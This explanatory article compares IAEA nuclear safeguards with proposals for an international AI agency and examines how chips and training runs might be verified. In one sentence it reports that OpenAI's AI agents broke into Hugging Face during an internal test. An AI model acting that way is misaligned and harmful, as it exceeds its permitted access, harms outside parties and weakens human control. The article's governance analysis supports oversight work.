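# The Vienna-based IAEA as a model for an international AI agency

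## What does the IAEA do, and how do its inspections work?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna, with formal ties to the United Nations. It promotes the civil use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Since 2023, company leaders, UN officials and academics have proposed a similar body for advanced artificial intelligence, often called an "IAEA for AI". This agency would set standards for the most capable AI systems, and in most proposals it would also send inspectors to check whether developers and governments complied.

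The IAEA's role is narrower than its reputation suggests. Its inspectors mostly count and measure nuclear material at sites that states have declared, and the agency cannot punish a state that cheats. It acquired most of its inspection work more than a decade after it opened.

### An agency older than its treaty

On 8 December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower gave the UN General Assembly the speech now known as "Atoms for Peace". He proposed that the nuclear powers hand over part of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency, which would store it and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation.

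States approved the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, in October 1956, and it took effect on 29 July 1957. Eighteen states had to ratify it first, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The full text appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The Statute provides for the bank of fissile material that Eisenhower proposed. Members may deposit material, and the agency must spread its stores so that no country or region holds a large concentration. The bank was little used because supplier states preferred to deal with their customers directly.

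The Statute also gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for nuclear material. This right covers only projects that the agency assists and arrangements whose parties have asked for safeguards, the agency's term for its accounting, monitoring and inspection. A country that built its own reactor with its own uranium and no outside help did not have to accept safeguards. Through the 1960s, safeguards therefore applied to particular reactors and shipments.

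The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) changed that. It opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, when the IAEA was in its thirteenth year. Every party without nuclear weapons must conclude an agreement with the IAEA that puts all its nuclear material in peaceful use under safeguards. The treaty's drafters gave the inspections to the IAEA instead of creating a new inspectorate. The IAEA is therefore a precedent for starting with a modest body and adding powers later, but this major addition required a second treaty, in which states accepted obligations that the Statute had not placed on them.

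### The bargain and the five exempt states

In return for forgoing nuclear weapons under the NPT, states without them got a recognised right to civil nuclear technology, a promise of help in using it, and an undertaking by the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. The IAEA provides the help, and for 2026 it expects to have about €129 million for technical cooperation, which pays for things like cancer care and training. This support is the main reason many poorer members belong to the agency. UN News' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026) reports that the director general, Rafael Grossi, called it indispensable for "a level playing field" at the agency's General Conference in September 2026.

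The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. It does not require them to accept any safeguards, but each has made what the IAEA calls a voluntary offer. The state lists some civil facilities, the IAEA picks a few to inspect, and the state may withdraw material from the arrangement. Inspectors applied safeguards at ten selected facilities across the five countries, according to a table from the IAEA's 2024 safeguards statement reproduced by Japan's atomic energy agency, the JAEA. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and still have agreements of the older type, which cover only specified items.

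This makes the model awkward to copy, since the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, and both countries are exempt.

### From declaration to conclusion

For all other states, the process starts with paperwork. A state must run a national system of accounts for its nuclear material and send the IAEA reports from it. It must also describe each facility's layout and equipment, where material enters and leaves, and how the operator measures it. For a new plant, the state must start providing this information as soon as the government decides to build. The agency uses these descriptions to divide the site into accounting zones and decide where to measure.

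Inspectors then visit and check the books against what is physically there. The arithmetic is that of a warehouse audit:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock as measured

If a plant starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 25 kg and ships out 20 kg, it should hold 45 kg. If a careful stocktake finds 44.6 kg, then 0.4 kg is unaccounted for. This doesn't necessarily mean theft. In plants that handle powders and liquids, the gap is rarely zero because some material sticks to pipes and every scale has an error. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is bigger than measurement error can explain. At a large plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, enough for several bombs.

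Inspectors do not measure every item. Suppose a store holds 300 identical cans of plutonium, and a cheat would have to swap 30 of them for dummies to get enough for one bomb. An inspector who opens 22 cans at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy, provided the test can tell a dummy from the real thing. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary classes a 90% detection probability as "high" and 20% as "low". The agency also tries to keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

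Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anybody has opened a container since the last inspection, and a camera over a storage pond records whether a crane has moved fuel. The 2022 edition of the glossary lists tricks the IAEA plans against, including falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another site for the length of an inspection. Inspectors also take samples for laboratory analysis. State officials may accompany the inspectors as long as this does not slow the inspectors down, and agency staff may not disclose industrial secrets they come across.

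In Vienna, the agency's permanent staff, the Secretariat, combines all this with satellite images and other information to draw a conclusion for each state every year. For 2024, it reached conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards. The other 15 had almost no declared nuclear material and were still using an old, simplified agreement that gives inspectors too little information to reach a conclusion.

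If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the director general, who passes it to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member states. Thirteen hold seats because they are the most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide or in their region, and the General Conference of all IAEA members elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Each Board member has one vote, most decisions need only a simple majority, and no member has a veto. When the Board finds that a state has broken its commitments, it calls on the state to remedy the violation and reports the case to all IAEA members and to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

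The IAEA has little enforcement power of its own. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares security agreements with AI in mind, describes the agency as having no authority to take action directly and as supplying information to others who do. That is mostly accurate, but the IAEA's Statute also allows the Board to cut off the agency's assistance and ask for its materials and equipment back, and the General Conference to suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. These measures are little threat to a state that receives little help from the agency. Decisions on sanctions or force rest with the Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states each hold a veto.

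### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors need to know how large a loss of nuclear material matters and how quickly they must detect it. The IAEA judges size by the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out. This is more than the physical minimum for a nuclear explosion because it allows for material lost in processing.

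The second answer starts from conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA assumes that a cheating state has already built the necessary plants and tested the rest of the bomb. It uses this estimate to set a detection goal for each kind of material.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
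|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The uranium figures count only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. "Highly enriched" means uranium-235 makes up at least 20% of the uranium. About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains 25 kg of uranium-235, as does 125 kg enriched to 20%.

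How often the IAEA aims to check 8 kg of plutonium depends on the plutonium's form. While it is locked in used fuel, it is intensely radioactive and a state would need months to extract it, so a check every three months is enough. Once a plant has separated it into oxide powder, the remaining work toward a weapon takes one to three weeks, so the goal becomes a check every month. Inspectors look for two kinds of theft. Frequent visits should catch material taken all at once, and the annual material balance should reveal material taken gradually over the year.

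As the top row of the table shows, a state holding plutonium metal could finish the parts in ten days, while the agency aims to notice within a month, so it could meet its goal and still notice too late. Both numbers are old, and an advisory group proposed the goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Critics have since argued that the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. The agency has kept them, and it was still citing the one-month goal to Iran in July 2025, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

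The thresholds have faults, but they are based on physics that changes little, so eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1977.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

All of this machinery tests whether a state's declarations are correct. Until the 1990s it did much less to test whether they were complete.

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards. Inspectors visited its declared research reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found no diversion. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear-weapons work and gave the IAEA far wider access than a normal safeguards agreement allows. Within months inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme employing thousands of people. Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium with giant electromagnets, a method most Western experts thought obsolete.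 Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no routine reason to enter.

Better accounting would not have found those magnets, because the programme ran largely outside the accounts. It might have caught another Iraqi plan, which the war stopped. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq started preparing to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel, hoping to make a single bomb before the inspectors noticed.

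Between 1992 and 1997 the Board approved a series of fixes to the inspection system. Some needed no new agreement, such as letting inspectors wipe surfaces in places they already visited, where a few stray particles can reveal that somebody has enriched uranium nearby. Others needed fresh consent from each state, so in 1997 the Board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that signs one must report on its uranium mines, related research, manufacture of enrichment equipment and every building on its nuclear sites, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit these places, with notice of usually 24 hours and sometimes two hours.

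The Protocol is voluntary. By the JAEA's table, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had one in force in 2024. With a Protocol and enough evidence, the Secretariat can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, including any it has not declared. It reached this "broader conclusion" for 75 states for 2025 and was still working towards it for another 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The agency can then reduce routine inspections at some of those 75 states' plants. In countries without a Protocol, it can usually conclude only that the declared material is where it should be.

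### Size and cost

The agency had 180 member states in July 2025. It also inspects in non-member states, because a state can have a safeguards agreement without being a member. In 2025 its inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states. They collected nearly 1,000 samples, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, and the agency bought more than 2,800 satellite images. These figures come from an IAEA video described in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

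The IAEA does this on a small budget. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) lists a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, of which €171.4 million goes to verification. Member states held the total at its 2025 level, with no allowance for inflation, although the amount of material under safeguards is at a record high. The agency must seek voluntary contributions to cover about €188 million of additional planned work.

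### Safety standards are a separate job

The same budget includes €42.8 million for nuclear safety and security, a quarter of what verification gets. Safety work deals with accidents. The agency publishes standards on matters such as reactor design and radiation doses, and sends teams of experts to review a country's plants or its regulator when the government invites them.

The safety standards also have a different legal basis from safeguards. Under the Statute, they bind the agency's own operations and the projects it assists. They apply to the rest of a country's nuclear industry only if the state asks, and national regulators enforce them. A country can ignore an IAEA safety recommendation without being reported to the Security Council. Some AI proposals that cite the IAEA are based on this advisory role rather than on safeguards, and they would require much less of governments.

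## Who has proposed an IAEA for AI, and what would it do?

The best-known proposal, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), calls for an agency of inspectors rather than advisers. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three co-founders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published the short post on 22 May 2023, six days after Altman brought up the IAEA in testimony to the US Senate. The comparison has since spread to the UN, academic papers and heads of government, though many who use it want an agency with much weaker powers.

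### OpenAI's 2023 post

The three founders were writing about superintelligence, meaning future systems far more capable than AI that merely matches people. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outdo experts in most fields and produce as much as one of the largest corporations. They wrote that the world would probably end up needing "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence projects.

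Oversight would start once a project passed a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the chips and processing used to train and run AI models). The founders gave no figure for either threshold. The choice between them matters because developers can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, but they learn what a model can do mostly by testing it afterwards.

Above the threshold, an international authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and control how widely they deployed a system and how they secured it. The power over deployment would go well beyond the IAEA's powers, since national regulators decide whether a reactor may run. The founders also suggested that governments might agree to cap how much the most advanced AI could improve each year, backed by the new organisation. Nuclear safeguards have no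 equivalent cap, since a state may build as many declared reactors as it likes.

The authority would cover "any effort" above the threshold, which would include government projects as well as companies' and leave no exempt group like the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. The founders suggested that companies first adopt some of the future agency's requirements voluntarily, and that individual countries then impose them. The post does not explain how national rules would turn into an international authority, nor does it propose a treaty, a voting system or any penalty for a government that refuses to let inspectors in.

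The founders were more specific about what the agency should not regulate. They said it should focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and let each country decide issues such as what an AI may say. They also wanted companies and open-source projects, which publish their models for others to use and modify, to be free to work below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. This exemption covered the AI systems of 2023, whose risks the founders thought comparable to those of other internet technologies.

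### The charge of self-interest

Critics soon accused OpenAI of asking for rules that would benefit it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on X in October 2023 that Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic were attempting "regulatory capture" of the AI industry. The argument is that strict rules protect whoever is already ahead, because rich companies can afford audits and licences while start-ups and volunteer groups cannot. Meta also had a stake, since it was giving its models away.

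OpenAI responds to the concern about regulatory capture by proposing to exempt models below a threshold. Altman wrote on Twitter in May 2023 that regulatory capture was bad and that regulators should leave those models alone. Under the post's terms, the burden would fall first on OpenAI and a few rivals of similar size. This is a fair answer for small developers, as long as the threshold stays high enough to exclude them.

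It is a weaker answer to a second complaint, that the exemption also covered everything OpenAI was selling at the time. In June 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in Time's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company had pressed European officials not to class general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk. A company can sincerely want strict control of future systems and light rules for present ones, but that position places no burden on the company until one of its own models crosses the threshold.

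The suspicion has lasted. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'* (Goldman, 2026) reported critics' view that OpenAI's April 2026 policy ideas were a cover for "regulatory nihilism". *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (ABC News, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both called for slower development of the most advanced AI and released new models within about a week.

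### What Altman has said since

Altman still makes the comparison, but with fewer specifics. He told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi on 19 February 2026 that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", and he wanted this body to be able to respond rapidly as circumstances changed. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026) contains no threshold, audits or limits on deployment. He made the remark near the end of an argument for spreading power widely, in which he warned that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". He also said early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. His wording had softened from "likely" in 2023 to "may", while the date he expected for superintelligence had come much closer.

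Three months later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the company would support a global body led by the United States, with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane said the body could resemble the IAEA. One way to create it would be to connect the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, with the AI safety institutes that other governments were setting up. Lehane described the IAEA as setting global safety standards for nuclear energy to prevent the spread of weapons, which conflates the agency's safety standards with its safeguards. A network of institutes that agree on standards would resemble the IAEA's advisory safety work.

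Altman added detail to the plan in a Financial Times article on 1 July 2026, proposing a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse the capabilities and risks of AI, and make the technology available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) lists the IAEA as one of his three models, alongside aviation safety rules and international financial standards. The offer of access is close to the bargain in the NPT and gives governments a reason to join, which the 2023 post lacked. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a comparison with the US Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft within one country.

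By September 2026 OpenAI was explicitly ruling out some of what its founders had once asked for. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, calls on the United States to lead work on international standards for the most capable models. It pays special attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. OpenAI lists an automated AI researcher among its own goals in the same document. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reported, the standards might cover:

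- how to measure progress towards self-improvement, and how much research inside a company runs without people
- which automated research should trigger an immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with shared levels of severity

The company wrote that these standards would not be "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put the standards into law. The company cited the precedents of aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards and keep their own authority.

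This could be the first stage of the 2023 plan, which also began with voluntary steps and national rules. OpenAI does want binding law at home. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) backed mandatory national safety requirements based on a model's capabilities. But the authority proposed in 2023 was meant to have power to restrict deployment, which is hard to reconcile with a promise that the standards will never amount to an approval requirement.

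Altman then addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Two months earlier, during an internal test, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. He asked for common standards on testing, risk assessment and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He also wanted incidents reported quickly and shared through secure channels. ABC News does not list an inspectorate among his specific requests.

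### Guterres and the UN

On 12 June 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's post, UN secretary-general António Guterres told reporters that he "would be favorable to the idea that we could have an artificial intelligence agency", and said it would be "inspired by what the international agency of atomic energy is today". Reuters reported that he also said "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations."

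A secretary-general can commission reports and call meetings, but only governments can grant an agency a right of entry, as they did in the IAEA's Statute and again in the NPT. Guterres never settled on one model. In July 2023 he told the Security Council that a new UN body might draw on the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. These do very different work, since the aviation body sets rules for air travel and the climate panel reviews research without carrying out inspections. UN News (2025) quotes him citing "nuclear arms control" and "aviation safety" as evidence that countries can agree on rules for dangerous technology.

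Guterres appointed an advisory body of outside experts in October 2023. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the group recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue among governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network and a fund to help poorer countries, a framework for data, and a small AI office inside the UN. It considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that point. Its members thought states might need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They also recognized that AI moves so fast that if states wait for a visible threat, their response could come too late.

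Governments took up the mildest parts of this list. In 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's first session, in Geneva in the summer of 2026, was open to all 193 UN members and had the panel's first report to work from, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's co-chairs, spoke before Altman at the Security Council in September and called the dangers "real and imminent", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

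Like the UN's climate panel, the AI panel assesses evidence. It has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records, however capable an AI system is or however much compute it uses. Guterres has since pushed for more, calling in Barbados on 23 November 2026 for a framework within a year. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so most of that work would fall to his successor.

### Three academic designs

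Researchers have mostly started from the jobs an international body might do, then asked which existing organisation does something similar. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and others, with co-authors from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, takes this approach and outlines four bodies. A commission would build expert agreement on what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. A governance organisation would set international standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A collaborative would develop advanced AI and share access to it, and a safety project would give researchers the computing power and models they need to make AI safer.

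That paper cites the IAEA mainly as a precedent for the governance organisation, alongside the civil aviation body and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and reviews how well countries apply them. The IAEA both spreads nuclear technology and checks on its use. Considering these jobs separately shows that they can conflict, which the phrase "IAEA for AI" tends to obscure. Ho and colleagues warned that an organisation set up to share advanced AI could also spread its dangerous uses. Inspectors can recount the uranium in a foreign reactor, but a copied model is much harder to recall.

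Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos (2023) surveyed the wider literature in *International AI Institutions* and sorted the proposals into seven models:

1. building scientific consensus
2. building political consensus and norms
3. coordinating national policy and regulation
4. enforcing standards or restrictions
5. stabilising crises and responding to emergencies
6. carrying out joint research
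7. distributing benefits and access

The IAEA fits the enforcement model most clearly, although its technical assistance also fits the last model. The agency OpenAI proposed in 2023 would be an enforcement body. The UN's scientific panel fits the first model and its Dialogue fits the second, while Altman's July 2026 forum mixes coordination with distribution. Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" can therefore disagree about nearly everything it would do.

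Haydn Belfield developed the enforcement version in more detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025). Under this proposal, each country would first regulate the largest training runs, identified by the amount of compute they use. Governments could require risk assessments, advance approval and reports on how data centres use their chips. An International AI Agency, built up in five phases, would then align and monitor these national systems. The agency would mainly assess the quality of each country's regulation, so companies would answer first to their own government.

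A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would press countries to take part by barring them from importing advanced AI chips if their regulation lacked the agency's certification. This closely copies the nuclear arrangement, in which the NPT added obligations that the IAEA's Statute lacked. The NPT also forbids its members to supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. Belfield likewise keeps the agency and the treaty separate, so that governments could create the agency before agreeing on any penalty.

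An import ban, however, gives countries that rely on foreign chips a strong reason to accept monitoring, but puts far less pressure on countries that can make their own or that control the supply. Those are largely the countries with the most advanced AI. Belfield's fourth institution, a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out the largest training runs, would put much of the most advanced work in one project, but would not by itself bring in China.

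### The September 2026 call

On 21 September, two days before Altman spoke at the Security Council, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement by a group of national leaders. "Frontier" models are those among the most capable at a given time. The leaders asked for something between the UN's panel and the authority OpenAI originally proposed. They asked companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

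The third request is for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. These are recognisably IAEA functions, but the statement does not mention the IAEA. Its wording is also cautious, since states would only "explore" an institution, which would "enable" verification and might leave the checking to someone else. Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, whereas under OpenAI's 2023 proposal it would have led to inspections and possible limits on deployment.

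| Proposal | Trigger | Main powers | Who must comply | Precedents named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Capability or compute, no figure given | Inspect, audit, restrict deployment | Any project above the threshold | IAEA |
| Belfield, 2025 | Training compute | Monitor and certify national regulation; a separate treaty restricts chips | States, and companies through national law | IAEA, NPT |
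| Altman, July 2026 | None reported | Set standards, analyse risks, offer access | Countries and companies that want access | IAEA, aviation, finance |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Frontier capability, by benchmarks | Shared standards, with no approval power | Nobody, unless a government adopts them | Aviation, finance |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | Capability thresholds | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | Left open | None |

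The call had 22 signatories at its launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. None of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) signed at launch. Other leaders can still endorse the statement.

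## Could inspectors check chips and AI models as they check uranium?

Most detailed plans for an AI inspectorate start with chips, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, while a trained model is a computer file. The comparison with uranium works fairly well for chips and the buildings that house them. It is weaker when inspectors need to know what the chips have been used for, and weakest when they must judge whether a finished model is dangerous.

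### What chips and uranium have in common

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can use export controls to keep the best chips from particular buyers. The computing that goes into a model can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

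Few companies can make the chips. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide produced the more advanced generations. Taiwan's TSMC dominated the most advanced class, with Samsung and Intel as its only rivals. An agency could monitor those plants much as the IAEA monitors enrichment plants, and record each chip before it left the plant.

This bottleneck may not last. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and the assessments Ansari collects range from "generations behind" to near parity with recent Western designs. The IAEA also cannot impose export controls itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that states apply them, alone or through groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An AI agency would likewise depend on chip-making states to apply them.

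### How many chips a large training run needs

Suppose a treaty required inspection of any training run above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in practice, then:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

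That is about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, networking and cooling. The run would need about 40 megawatts continuously, enough for more than 30,000 American homes. By Ansari's figures, training the BLOOM language model took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, and this run would take about 270 times as much.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are a little over twice as fast at this kind of arithmetic. Each might perform 9 × 10^14 useful operations per second and draw 2 kilowatts in total. The same run would need only about 1.3 million chip-days, or 13,000 chips for 100 days, and about 26 megawatts.

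On size and power alone, a big training run is much harder to hide than a bomb's worth of uranium. The IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235 would fill less than a litre and a half as metal, and someone could carry it out of a plant in a rucksack. The 29,000 H100s would fill more than 3,600 servers weighing several hundred tonnes.

But counting chips won't show an inspector that they have trained a forbidden model, because they are still in their racks afterwards, whereas uranium that goes into a bomb is missing from the store. The threshold is a number of chips multiplied by time, so a developer can trade one for the other. 2,900 chips would finish the same run in 1,000 days, and 290,000 would finish it in ten.

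The accounts would therefore have to be precise. A site with 100,000 H100s has 10 million chip-days available every 100 days, so a run that used 2.9 million would leave 29% of them unaccounted for. Over a year, the same run would take up 8% of the site's capacity, and less than 1% of the capacity of a country with a million such chips. A national audit with a 1% error would miss it, and the IAEA has the same problem with measurement error at large plutonium plants. Monthly checks would catch the 100-day run about a third of the way through, but the ten-day run could be over before inspectors visited.

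### Counterparts for the IAEA's tools

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools used by the IAEA's safeguards department, both for computing hardware and for model development. Krawec considered how hard each counterpart would be to build, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. Of three examined in detail, Krawec rated a public database of open-source information high for feasibility, voluntary reporting by developers medium, and compulsory hardware inventories low.

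These ratings mostly reflect whether anyone has the authority to act. The inventories score low because no organization has the power to demand them, while the database scores high because it can be kept without permission. Ansari grades 20 hardware mechanisms by engineering readiness. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering work but no basic research, and those marked "needs research" are plausible but have no working prototype. The table matches some of the 20 mechanisms to the IAEA tools they most resemble.

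| IAEA tool | Proposed AI counterpart | Ansari's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Registry of individual chips | Near-term |
| Material accounting | Counter of operations built into the chip | Needs research |
| Seals and cameras | Data-centre inspections | Deployable now |
| Seals and cameras | On-chip location checks | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| Sampling | Re-running parts of a recorded training run | Needs research |
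| Search for undeclared sites | Power monitoring and trade data | Deployable now, though power data gives only coarse detection |

**Declarations.** Under Krawec's proposal, data centre operators would confidentially report their chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment to a central authority, as states report nuclear material. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting earlier, with a global registry that tracks chips from production to the organisations that use them. Without a treaty, developers can only volunteer information. They already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Krawec suggests adding known cases of misuse and the detailed results of attempts to make the model misbehave.

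**Accounting and sampling.** Since a chip count can't show what the chips did, the accounts have to cover their work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a record of its workloads, inspectors check the record, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run:

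unexplained chip-hours = (chips × hours) − chip-hours in verified workloads

Inspectors could apply the IAEA's material balance to AI chips by counting chip-hours instead of kilograms. The remainder would rarely be zero, as is also true for plutonium, because chips break down and sit idle.

Checking the training record is the hard part. In one method, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training, and a verifier repeats some stretches to see whether the results match. As with the IAEA's plutonium cans, a small random sample would probably include a false stretch if a tenth of the record were false. But the verifier must be able to tell a false stretch from a true one by repeating it, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the unsolved problems. The developer also won't want to show a rival its code and data, so the two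 sides need a computing cluster that both trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Chips could instead keep the record themselves. The H100 already counts its operations and data traffic, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and an owner can reach them through the chip's firmware. Onni Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari, estimate that a version fit for governance would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Baker and colleagues also propose devices outside the chip, such as sensors that record power use and taps on the cables between chips, some of which could be added to existing hardware. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the on-chip and off-chip methods until there is much more research.

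**Seals and cameras.** Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and putting up cameras to make sure none leave. There is a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and watched every truck that came out. By contrast, the IAEA covers more than 1,300 facilities and other locations with a core group of about 275 inspectors. This is possible only because equipment monitors the sites between visits.

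Past treaties suggest that an AI agency would rely on such equipment too. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They sorted the mechanisms by whether the inspecting was done by the parties themselves, a body created by the treaty, or an existing organisation. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and institutional inspectors 4.9% of the time, while multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. The researchers conclude from this that an AI agency should monitor computing continuously and send people when something looks wrong.

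Their analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026. It counts what treaties provided for, so it can't show that remote monitoring caught more cheating. Remote monitoring also depends on the equipment staying in place. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, and outsiders have since had to rely on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data, according to an article from Georgia Tech. An AI agency that lost its cameras would have the same gap in monitoring, during which the chips could do a lot of computing.

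A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent must be within 1,500 km of the server. A slow connection can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this for under $1 million over several years. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location.

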